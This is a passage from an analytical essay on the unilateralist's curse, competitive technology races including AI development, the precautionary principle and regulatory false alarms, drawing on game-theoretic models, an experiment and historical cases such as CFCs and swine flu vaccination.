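The curse can matter even for catastrophes, because errors in estimating harm can grow with the harm at stake. If errors stayed the same size, fewer agents would misjudge a very harmful action. But people who disagree about a catastrophe usually disagree about its probability, and without data their estimates can differ enormously. If a technology has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a billion people, the expected toll is a million deaths. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million expects only 1,000 deaths.

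The same bias works in reverse when any one agent can block an action. If a project has a true value of +1 and each of five governments can veto it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly does so. Requiring every team's consent would therefore block too many worthwhile projects.

Bostrom and his co-authors give a historical example. In the late 1970s, staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it. The staff believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his co-authors say it may be too soon to tell whether publication was a mistake.

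Bostrom and colleagues are more confident about the example of Australia's rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two from England for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have released rabbits, and it took only one person to do it. But Bostrom and colleagues do not show that anyone else had considered the idea and rejected it as dangerous. If nobody had, the rabbits were a hidden hazard, and Austin would not have learned of it by consulting his neighbours.

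### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity to counter the curse. Someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, just enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

The most direct remedy is collective deliberation, in which the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But the agents may not know about each other, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. If they disagree about whether to publish dangerous information, sharing it with each other may itself do the damage.

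In an approach called meta-rationality, each agent corrects its own estimate. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize, and bids less to allow for this. Similarly, an agent can ask what the action is probably worth if every other agent's estimate is lower. In one example, good and bad actions are equally common and the errors are as large as the typical differences in value. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. Two agents should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require about 1.

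This caution has little downside. With four agents and a threshold of 1, an action with a true value of −1 goes ahead about 9 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent. A good action with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time, because any one of the four can start it. But people rarely know how many others could act or how large everyone's errors are, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the calculation will often be impractical.

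Under moral deference, agents keep their opinions but let the group decide what to do. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would return the chance of a wrong action to the 16 per cent of a single agent. With five voters and a true value of −1, a majority wrongly approves about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when anyone can act alone. Where a vote is impossible, each agent could imagine one and follow the likely result.

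It is hard to decide who should vote. If only those able to act may vote, a country that intends to ignore the result has a say, but a country that never developed the technology because it thought it too dangerous does not. Deferring to national law has a similar weakness, because the most permissive country then decides for the rest. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that universal conformity might have held back valuable work by past dissenters.

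In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks that existing institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for testing despite signs of side effects, because later tests are designed to find them. Most entrepreneurs overestimate their ideas, yet society gains from letting them try. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet against the world's objections, since countries are used to negotiating about such things.

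Armstrong expects the curse to do the most damage where these protections are missing, as with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. For example, researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended the work by citing internal reviews designed for ordinary experiments. Armstrong sees no reason to think such reviews could handle a small chance of an enormous disaster. A catastrophic new technology could fall into all three categories.

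### A danger that nobody sees

These remedies all work only if someone in the group judges the danger correctly. If no team can see a hazard, they all make the same mistake, and consulting each other only confirms it.

This happens in the model when the teams' errors have a part in common. Suppose a technology's true value is −1, but every team has overlooked the same process and so overestimates the value by 2, plus or minus its own random error. The technology now looks worth about +1. A single team would approve it 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of five would do so 97 per cent of the time. Voting makes approval more likely here because it cancels the random errors, and only a random error in the cautious direction could have led a team to reject the technology. The teams would vote in exactly the same way if the technology were far more harmful, with a true value of −100, and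 the shared error were 101.

Voting can't eliminate errors that voters partly share. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models voters whose judgements all depend partly on one common factor, and finds that a majority can still be wrong however many vote. If each voter has a 16 per cent chance of approving a bad proposal and the judgements have a correlation of 0.5, a very large committee would approve it about 8 per cent of the time. If the judgements were independent, that rate would fall almost to zero.

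The unilateralist's curse therefore cannot explain why companies adopted CFCs in 1928, when no manufacturer had reason to worry about the ozone layer. It became relevant in 1974, after chemists published a warning that each company and government could believe or dismiss. Until someone suspects a danger, teams cannot disagree about it, so the number of teams does not matter in this way.

A group that may share a blind spot also has reason to examine a dissenter's argument instead of just counting votes. But dissenters are often wrong, as Commander Pate was about typhoons before the Castle Bravo nuclear test.

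### When teams compete

Competition can make teams take risks that all of them recognise. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for AI but say it also applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Capability mostly decides the race if μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by choosing a lower s if μ is small. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

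A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

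s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams, n. A team with many rivals is unlikely to be the one that builds the technology, so its own precautions will probably never matter. The advantage it gets from cutting them does not shrink in the same way as rivals are added.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1.

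| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, their own or each other's, than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When every team's capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, though one with a comfortable lead can be careful.

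More competitors can make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a great deal (μ = 5) and enmity is moderate (e = 0.5). The chance of disaster then falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues still think that merging teams would usually help, as would anything that made teams mind losing less.

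Their finding about information seems to conflict with a point made by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Governments cannot count AI as they count missiles, so the United States and China might go to war because each believes it would win. Both claims could be true, since ignorance about a rival might reduce carelessness and still make war more likely.

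### Less time to look

In the race model, each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the model does not directly cover hazards that teams have not noticed. But a race can still make these hazards more dangerous, because the precautions that teams drop include those that might have revealed them, such as small trials, long-term monitoring and outside review. Teams are tempted to cut these precautions because nobody can say beforehand what they would find.

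*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the chance that a technology is safe after τ years of safety research as 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is now the mathematical constant and λ is how fast researchers learn. The same formula can represent the chance of finding a particular hidden hazard before launch. If λ is 0.2 a year, ten years of study would give an 86 per cent chance of finding the hazard. A race that left only two years would reduce this to 33 per cent.

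In practice, λ varies widely between hazards, and for some it stays close to zero for decades. Delaying the sale of CFCs by five years would probably have achieved nothing, because the chemistry and instruments needed to find the hazard did not exist yet. But an experiment with potted wheat was enough to find the hazard of the engineered bacterium SDF20. A race therefore does the most harm when available methods would find the hazard within a few years but the teams launch within a few months.

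### A catastrophe that everyone shares

One might expect teams to slow down if the possible catastrophe were bad enough, since they would suffer too. Tan argues that in some races it would make no difference. Suppose two rivals are close to finishing a technology worth V to whoever launches it safely. The launch costs I and is safe with probability π. If it fails, each side loses D. If it succeeds, the loser of the race receives a share S of the prize. The expected results are:

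- For the team that launches: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the team that waits: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same on both lines, so it cancels when a team compares them. Launching is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), no matter how large D is.

Suppose the launch costs 10 and is safe 90 per cent of the time, and the loser gets nothing. Each team will launch if the prize is worth more than about 11. If a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000, launching has a positive expected value for the launching team only when the prize is above 122. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Raising the cost of catastrophe to 10,000 moves the upper figure to 1,122 but leaves the lower one at 11.

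The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one team waits, the other launches at the same moment with the same chance of failure. A team has good reason to care about D if its restraint would persuade its rival to wait. Tan acknowledges that in another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), a large enough shared loss can make mutual restraint stable before a race begins.

Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop such a race, because the winner would still take everything. But his own formula suggests that if an accident convinced both teams that a launch was half as likely to be safe as they had thought, the prize would have to be twice as large before either launched. An accident that only made them expect a worse catastrophe would have no effect.

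Fear of catastrophe can even speed teams up. If a team thinks its own launch would be safe 90 per cent of the time and its rival's only 80 per cent, launching first appears to cut the expected loss by a tenth of D. With D at 1,000, that is worth 100, ten times the cost of launching, so the team would launch even if the technology had no other value. This only loosely resembles the unilateralist's curse, though Tan regards it as a formal version. The curse comes from one team's mistake about a technology's value, whereas here both teams may hurry because each believes it is the safer one, though at least one must be wrong.

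*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers how fast competing AI companies would develop their models rather than when they would launch them. The danger falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so going slower can save lives. But a company that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, and it improves its chance of winning a commercial prize that some company will win however fast they all go. The table shows how long the companies take to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

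| Arrangement | Computing power spent on making models more capable | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The model cannot show that real companies race this hard, because Gan chose the settings that produce that result, but it can show how the outcome changes with the arrangement. When Gan started from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule still reduced it to about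 4 per cent.

Gan also tested what one careful company could achieve alone. If one of the three slows to the pace the common rule would set, the others cut their research spending only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Extra safety work also reduces risk less when companies are racing. When every company in the model raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the racing companies respond by speeding up, and the risk falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the risk is about 4 per cent with the same share devoted to safety. In September 2026, six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development. Gan therefore expects it to have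 little effect on speed.

Delay reduces the danger in this model only because researchers use the time to learn. Without that learning, delay would increase the danger because people would be exposed to dangerous systems for longer. An agreement to slow down would likewise help with a hidden hazard only if somebody used the extra months to look for it.

One of Gan's results conflicts with the lesson of the unilateralist's curse. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the common pace. But publication also gives the discoveries to anyone else who can use them, which increases the number of teams able to act alone. The model leaves out foreign rivals, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

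### How people behave in a race

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment. The analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were level.

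A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the last group, two people who always played Unsafe each faced a 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, while two who always played Safe would have split the prize at no risk. Participants in every group still chose Unsafe often.

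The researchers had registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the data supported neither. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60 per cent as with 90, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When the players were level and a person had just played Safe, the odds of that person playing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

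The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left each person's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among people who had just played Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. The researchers also found this pattern after their predictions had failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

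The experiment did not test Tan's claim about losses that everyone shares, because players risked only their own earnings. Every player also had a rival, so the results do not show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without one. But if careless moves do provoke careless replies, a team that wrongly believes its rivals are racing could start the race itself. Rendall and colleagues fear this could happen between the United States and China. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, but Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

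### When caution pays

Critics of the race models can reply that companies often profit from being careful. Customers avoid products that fail, courts make companies pay for harm, and an accident can ruin a reputation. In *Racing to the Precipice*, precautions make a disaster less likely but always slow a team down. Gan leaves revenue from customers out of the companies' payoffs. A reader in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the race model on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that developers will have to make their systems safe in at least some respects for them to work in the real world.

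Suppose the model also included customers' preference for reliable products, and that this preference made up for half the speed a team loses through its precautions. In the case with five teams that know nobody's capability, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 per cent. If precautions did not slow teams down at all, the teams would have no reason to cut them.

Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Demand for refrigerators that could not poison a household helped to spread CFCs. Reputation has the same limit, because a household could blame the manufacturer for an ammonia leak, but nobody could trace damage to the ozone layer to a particular refrigerator.

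A large enough liability could do more. In Tan's model, a developer pays a deposit before launching and forfeits it by launching without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice what each side would lose in a catastrophe. Tan admits that no company or government could pay this for a global disaster, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some launches. Sharing the prize could also work. With the figures used earlier (a launch that costs 10 and is safe 90 per cent of the time, and a loss of 1,000 each), the loser of the race would have to receive about 48 per cent of the prize.

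A safety certificate covers only the dangers that certifiers know how to test for, so CFCs would have received one in 1930. Making a company pay for any harm its product causes gives it a better reason to look for unknown hazards. That reason is weaker if the damages would exceed what the company could pay, or if the harm would appear only after the people responsible had gone. Thomas Midgley, who introduced CFCs, died in 1944, thirty years before anyone linked them to ozone depletion.

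## Whether the same reasoning would have blocked earlier technologies

In 1900 nobody knew everything that electricity might do, and more companies were building power stations every year. An adviser could have used the argument about hidden hazards to oppose them. Someone could have made the same case against Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine in 1800, and against railways a few decades later. The four premises would have seemed as reasonable then as they do now, yet a government that stopped these technologies would have given up huge gains in health and wealth. Critics conclude that people have little reason to follow the argument now, because following it then would have been such a bad mistake.

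The argument's premises imply only that proliferation raises the risk of catastrophe. A minister in 1900 could have believed this about power stations, judged the extra risk to be tiny, and let companies build them anyway. To justify a ban, the minister would also have needed a rule against any technology that might carry a catastrophic hidden hazard. The objection that the same reasoning would have blocked electricity is a reductio ad absurdum that depends on this rule, which the critic has added. Electricity's success is evidence against the rule, but it does not show that any of the premises is false.

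### Precaution and what it costs

Rules of this kind are versions of the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger versions, people who want to do something that might be harmful must first show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Paralyzing Principle*, written for the Cato Institute, that the strong version is not limited to serious or irreversible harm.

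In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment. A government that refuses a vaccine because it might have unknown side effects leaves people exposed to the disease. Since both approving and refusing the vaccine could cause harm, the strong principle would rule out both.

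This criticism is hard to combine with the historical objection. If the strong principle forbids everything, it would not have blocked electricity in particular, because it would also have forbidden people to keep lighting their homes with gas and candles. In practice, people who invoke the principle usually consider the risks of the new technology and overlook those of the old one, and the historical objection is a fair criticism of that habit.

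Much of the paralysis disappears if the principle covers only catastrophes. Households that kept their ammonia refrigerators in 1928 risked being poisoned, but there was no chance that 15 per cent of humanity would die. The paralysis returns when a technology might prevent a catastrophe. A new way of making vaccines quickly could stop a terrible pandemic, but it could also help someone start one. A rule against risking catastrophe doesn't settle such cases, so people have to compare the two risks.

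Max More, a philosopher who favours rapid technological progress, wanted to replace the precautionary principle. He drafted an alternative, based largely on discussions at a 2004 summit, and published it as *The Proactionary Principle*. The revised version (2005) starts from the freedom to innovate, which it treats as highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. It calls for people to count lost opportunities as fully as direct effects, and for any restriction to be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm.

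More's rule corrects a bias, because nobody can point to the people whom an abandoned technology would have saved. It also allows for benefits that nobody foresees. Advocates of electricity in 1900 talked about lighting and motors, and could not have counted intensive care units among the gains. But the rule is hard to apply to a hidden hazard. A restriction cannot be in proportion to a probability that nobody knows, and an official who enters an unknown risk as zero will approve everything. Sunstein prefers cost-benefit analysis, which he and a co-author defend in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), but it has the same problem.

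### People who acted alone

History also raises a problem for the principle of conformity, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas propose as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. In their 2013 draft, they concede that following the principle in the past might not have made the world better, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They call it "embarrassing" for their argument that Galileo, for example, should apparently have obeyed the Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun.

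*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, the version published in 2016, makes the general concession without mentioning Galileo. Its example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of the officials who could have leaked the papers presumably thought it would be wrong. The three philosophers suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public, who might have wanted to know. This makes his leak compatible with the principle, but it also lets dissenters choose voters who are likely to agree with them.

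The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands before other physicians accepted that this saved lives; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from loyalty to friends to the threat of losing funding or even going to prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. It also argues that where caution really matters, as with weapons, the dangers are widely understood.

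That answer fails for hidden hazards, which by definition nobody has understood. The examples are also a poor test, because people remember these four for being right, and none of them released a new technology that could have harmed the whole world. Petrov chose restraint. A reader of the essay points out that the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, but Galileo and the Church, or Ellsberg and his colleagues, may have wanted different things.

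Bostrom and colleagues reply, among other things, that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, perhaps because the successes were larger and rarer. This is plausible, but a few very large successes can outweigh many small failures. If nine people each did one unit of harm and a tenth person did 20 units of good, nine of the ten would have been wrong, but the world would still have gained 11 units.

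Their more interesting reply is that past societies were too deferential. If scholars were afraid to contradict authority, the boldest acting on their own would have brought dissent closer to the right level. The curse could then have done more good than harm in the past, even if people should correct for it now.

The model from the previous section shows how much this depends on the pressure that remains. With four people able to act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the action's value at above about 1. Suppose fear of disgrace already makes them this cautious, and they then adopt the principle of conformity as well, so that each waits for an estimate above 2. A harmful action with a true value of −1 now happens 0.5 per cent of the time, down from 9, but a good action with a value of +1 happens only 50 per cent of the time, down from 94. Bostrom and colleagues accept that this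 could happen, and compare it to putting a new boot on one foot while keeping an old moccasin on the other.

They suspect that the old pressure has weakened in science, where prizes now go to people who are original or first. The essay says plenty of pressure remains. Neither side has measured it, and it probably varies by field. For example, a researcher who publishes a surprising result may win admiration, while an employee who criticises a product may lose a job, though either might be helping or harming the public.

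### One lucky bet

In the 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that humanity may have been lucky, as a gambler can bet foolishly and still win. A foolish strategy would be unlikely to win thousands of independent bets, but the bets on science and innovation may not have been independent. If they all depended on the same fact, humanity in effect made a single bet, and winning it is not surprising.

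This explains how past boldness could have been unwise given what people knew then. It is a weaker guide to what they should do next, because whatever made the boldness succeed may still be true. Suppose the gambler won because the dice were loaded in his favour. He did not know this when he placed the bet, but after many wins he has good reason to suspect it and keep playing. Similarly, if past technologies were safe because nature contains few easy routes to catastrophe, the next one is likely to be safe too.

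If earlier technologies all turned out to be safe for the same reason, their record is evidence about that reason. The reply that they were safe by luck therefore supports caution only if something has changed. For example, the safety of engineered organisms and advanced AI might depend on different facts from those that made steam engines safe. Bostrom and colleagues conclude too quickly that if past success was due to luck, people can adopt the principle of conformity without worrying about history.

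### Whether older technologies could have done as much harm

The scale of possible harm may have changed. A badly built railway can kill its passengers and a faulty power station can burn down, but other companies can learn from the accident. On this view, a cautious adviser in 1900 had no reason to object to electricity, because the worst harm it could cause was local.

In the comments on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, one reader argues that today's technology is different, and another replies that every age could have said the same. The second reader is right that the claim needs evidence, but there is some evidence for it. Until 1945, no government could have destroyed a distant city in an afternoon, and an infection that once took weeks to travel by ship can now travel by aircraft in hours.

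But the contrast is less sharp than it looks, because railways and power stations burned coal, which released carbon dioxide. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees, and later wrote that people in cold countries might welcome the change. So two of the critics' three favourite examples had a global effect that their builders had not considered. It has fallen well short of a catastrophe so far, and nobody could sensibly wish railways had never existed. Still, the effect could spread everywhere and last for centuries, and it began long before anyone thought of such effects as a special category.

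A related reply is that the record is biased because only survivors can look back on it, though this matters little for a catastrophe that leaves most people alive. Critics make a more ordinary selection error when they cite electricity, railways and vaccines, which all turned out well. A list that began with leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs would give a different impression. A complete list would still heavily favour innovation, so the selection error weakens the objection but does not refute it.

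### Precaution only against ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a strong rule meant to let ordinary progress continue. The rule applies only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. Where ruin is possible, the rule requires near-certainty of safety before anyone proceeds. Other risks go to ordinary risk management, in which people weigh costs against benefits.

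Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who accepts a one in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of being ruined. Because ruin is permanent, they want people to treat any genuine risk of it as if it were inevitable. However, ruin does not become inevitable if the risks shrink fast enough. If the first risk were one in 10,000 and each new risk were half the size of the one before, the total would never exceed one in 5,000. Whether people get better at avoiding ruin fast enough is an empirical question.

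They also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any nonzero chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. But Sunstein's problem returns if inaction also carries some chance of ruin. Refusing a technology that might deflect an asteroid would then have infinite expected harm too, and nobody can compare the two infinities. The argument also does not apply to most catastrophes at Bostrom's threshold, because people could recover from them.

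Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of paralysis by distinguishing local harm from global ruin, a difference they say Sunstein overlooks. A person killed while crossing the road does not cause everyone else to die. Progress has come from small experiments whose failures were local and instructive, and their rule would still allow these. They also reject the objection from history, since one player's survival does not make Russian roulette safe. A calm record can mislead people in a tightly connected system, as it misled bankers who relied on the quiet decades before the 2008 financial crisis.

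### Drawing the line in advance

All this depends on being able to tell which technologies could cause ruin before anyone uses them. Taleb and colleagues claim that scientists can reliably do so without knowing the specific danger, by studying how harm could travel. They sort some technologies as follows:

- Vaccination falls outside the rule because they see no systemic risk in it.
- Antibiotics also fall outside it, provided their use stays local.
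- Small amounts of nuclear power fall outside it, though large amounts might not.
- Genetically modified crops fall inside it, because they can spread and interbreed with wild plants, and because farmers grow the same few varieties over vast areas.

The test has some merit. In 1928 nobody could have predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but chemists knew that the gases were extremely stable. An assessor who asked where they would go after leaking could have worked out that they would build up and spread around the world. That would have been a reason to study them further, even if nobody knew what harm they might do.

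Applied consistently, though, the test covers more technologies than Taleb and colleagues acknowledge. Carbon dioxide also spreads globally, so the rule would have covered coal-fired railways and power stations once there were enough of them. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can pass from child to child and, in rare cases, regain the power to paralyse. Antibiotic use promotes resistant bacteria, which also cross borders. If all of these count as systemic, the historical objection applies to the narrow rule as well, because that rule would have held back some of the most valuable technologies ever developed.

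Their treatment of crops has a similar weakness. Critics point out that Europeans adopted potatoes and tomatoes from the Americas without disaster. Taleb and colleagues answer that farmers had bred these plants slowly in their original surroundings, so any harmful variety would have died out. But nobody had tested the plants in Europe, which was a new environment for them. Elsewhere in the paper, Taleb and colleagues use the potato to illustrate the danger of relying on one crop. Slow breeding did not prevent the Irish famine of the 1840s, which killed about a million people after a disease destroyed potatoes that were nearly all alike.

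"The Precautionary Principle" is also dismissive of the people who might benefit from modified crops. It compares promoting the crops as a remedy for hunger to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. The comparison assumes a known danger, but whether modified crops pose one is disputed. The paper's better argument is that other remedies exist. More than 40 per cent of the American maize crop was going into fuel, and health services can supply vitamin A without the modified "golden rice" designed to provide it. Accepting a possible danger is harder to justify when a safer method would bring most of the same benefit.

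### The break-even risk

Instead of looking for a sharp line between ruin and everything else, one can ask how much risk a given benefit is worth. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B, and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that costs L. Ignoring other effects, people should go ahead if

p < B/L

If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as an average technology does good, the break-even risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent per technology. If people have introduced 1,000 technologies without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 0.3 per cent on the risk from each. The true risk could be zero, or it could be 0.2 per cent, in which case people should have stopped long ago, so the record does not show whether going ahead was wise.

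Laplace's rule of succession puts the risk from the next technology at one in 1,002. That is almost exactly the break-even risk, so a small change in the starting assumptions would reverse the advice.

The record is more informative about technologies with larger benefits. The table shows how long a clean record would have to be before the limit fell to the break-even risk.

| Cost of a catastrophe compared with the technology's benefit | Break-even risk | Safe technologies needed |
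|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 30 |
| 100 times | 1% | 300 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 3 million |

Vaccines belong near the top of this table. If they save 120 million lives and the feared catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion, the break-even risk is 10 per cent, and no sensible person in 1800 would have put the danger of cowpox that high. A slightly better refrigerant belongs much further down. In the critics' examples, even someone worried about hidden hazards would have gone ahead after a fair comparison, so these examples are weak evidence about technologies with modest benefits.

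The calculation wrongly treats all 1,000 technologies as trials of the same sort. It also requires a value for L. If the catastrophe is extinction and future generations count, L may be so large that the break-even risk is close to zero. But people usually underestimate B for the most important inventions, since their best uses come later.

The same comparison applies to each additional team. In the earlier example of teams that fail separately, going from 5 teams to 50 raised the ten-year risk from 4.9 to 39.4 per cent. To justify that increase, the extra 45 teams would have to add benefits about a third as large as the harm from the catastrophe. Extra electricity companies would easily have passed this test, because they brought power to more homes and added almost no risk of catastrophe.

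### False alarms

Critics of precaution often say that regulators have repeatedly restricted things that proved harmless. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 collection of ignored warnings, it asked industry representatives for examples of such cases but received no suitable ones. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner (2013) searched more thoroughly and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. The study first appeared in a journal as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

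They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with high confidence, that the risk did not exist. Their list breaks down as follows.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only one of several dangers | 7 |
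| Acting against one risk could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Some of the supposed false alarms now appear to have been real. A 1994 book dismissed the destruction of the ozone layer, a year before three chemists won the Nobel Prize for explaining it. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

Their figures do not fully support this. The largest group is the 32 undecided cases, and it is large partly because it is so hard to prove that something is harmless. If all 32 turned out to be safe, there could be as many as 36 false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the researchers counted some risks as real without evidence that anyone had been or could be harmed. In one case they treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence of danger. They also counted monosodium glutamate, a common flavour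 enhancer, as a real risk, although American food regulators class it as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

In at least two of the four confirmed cases, the decision did not keep a technology off the market. In 1971 American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because they expected the previous year's fungus to do as much damage again. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to matter in humans.

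In 1976, a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme after reports of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and the pandemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee hardly discussed this. The case supports Sunstein's view that precautions carry risks of their own. Taleb and colleagues likewise warn against adding a new intervention to prevent a feared harm, and prefer to remove whatever is causing the danger.

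Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. American regulators had approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon by 1963. They withdrew the approval for bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no further uses until 1983. By then the World Health Organization had judged the process safe at normal doses.

The list of public disputes contains only one confirmed case in which precaution held back a harmless technology, fewer than critics of regulation might expect. But the list cannot include inventions that people dropped because they expected regulators to reject them, or never thought of because nobody would pay for the work.

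### The price of waiting

American officials estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year by preventing illness. At that rate, a mistaken delay of fifteen years would cost up to $750 million. This probably overstates what the regulators cost the public, because many consumers did not want irradiated food even when they could buy it, and better hygiene can prevent some of the same infections.

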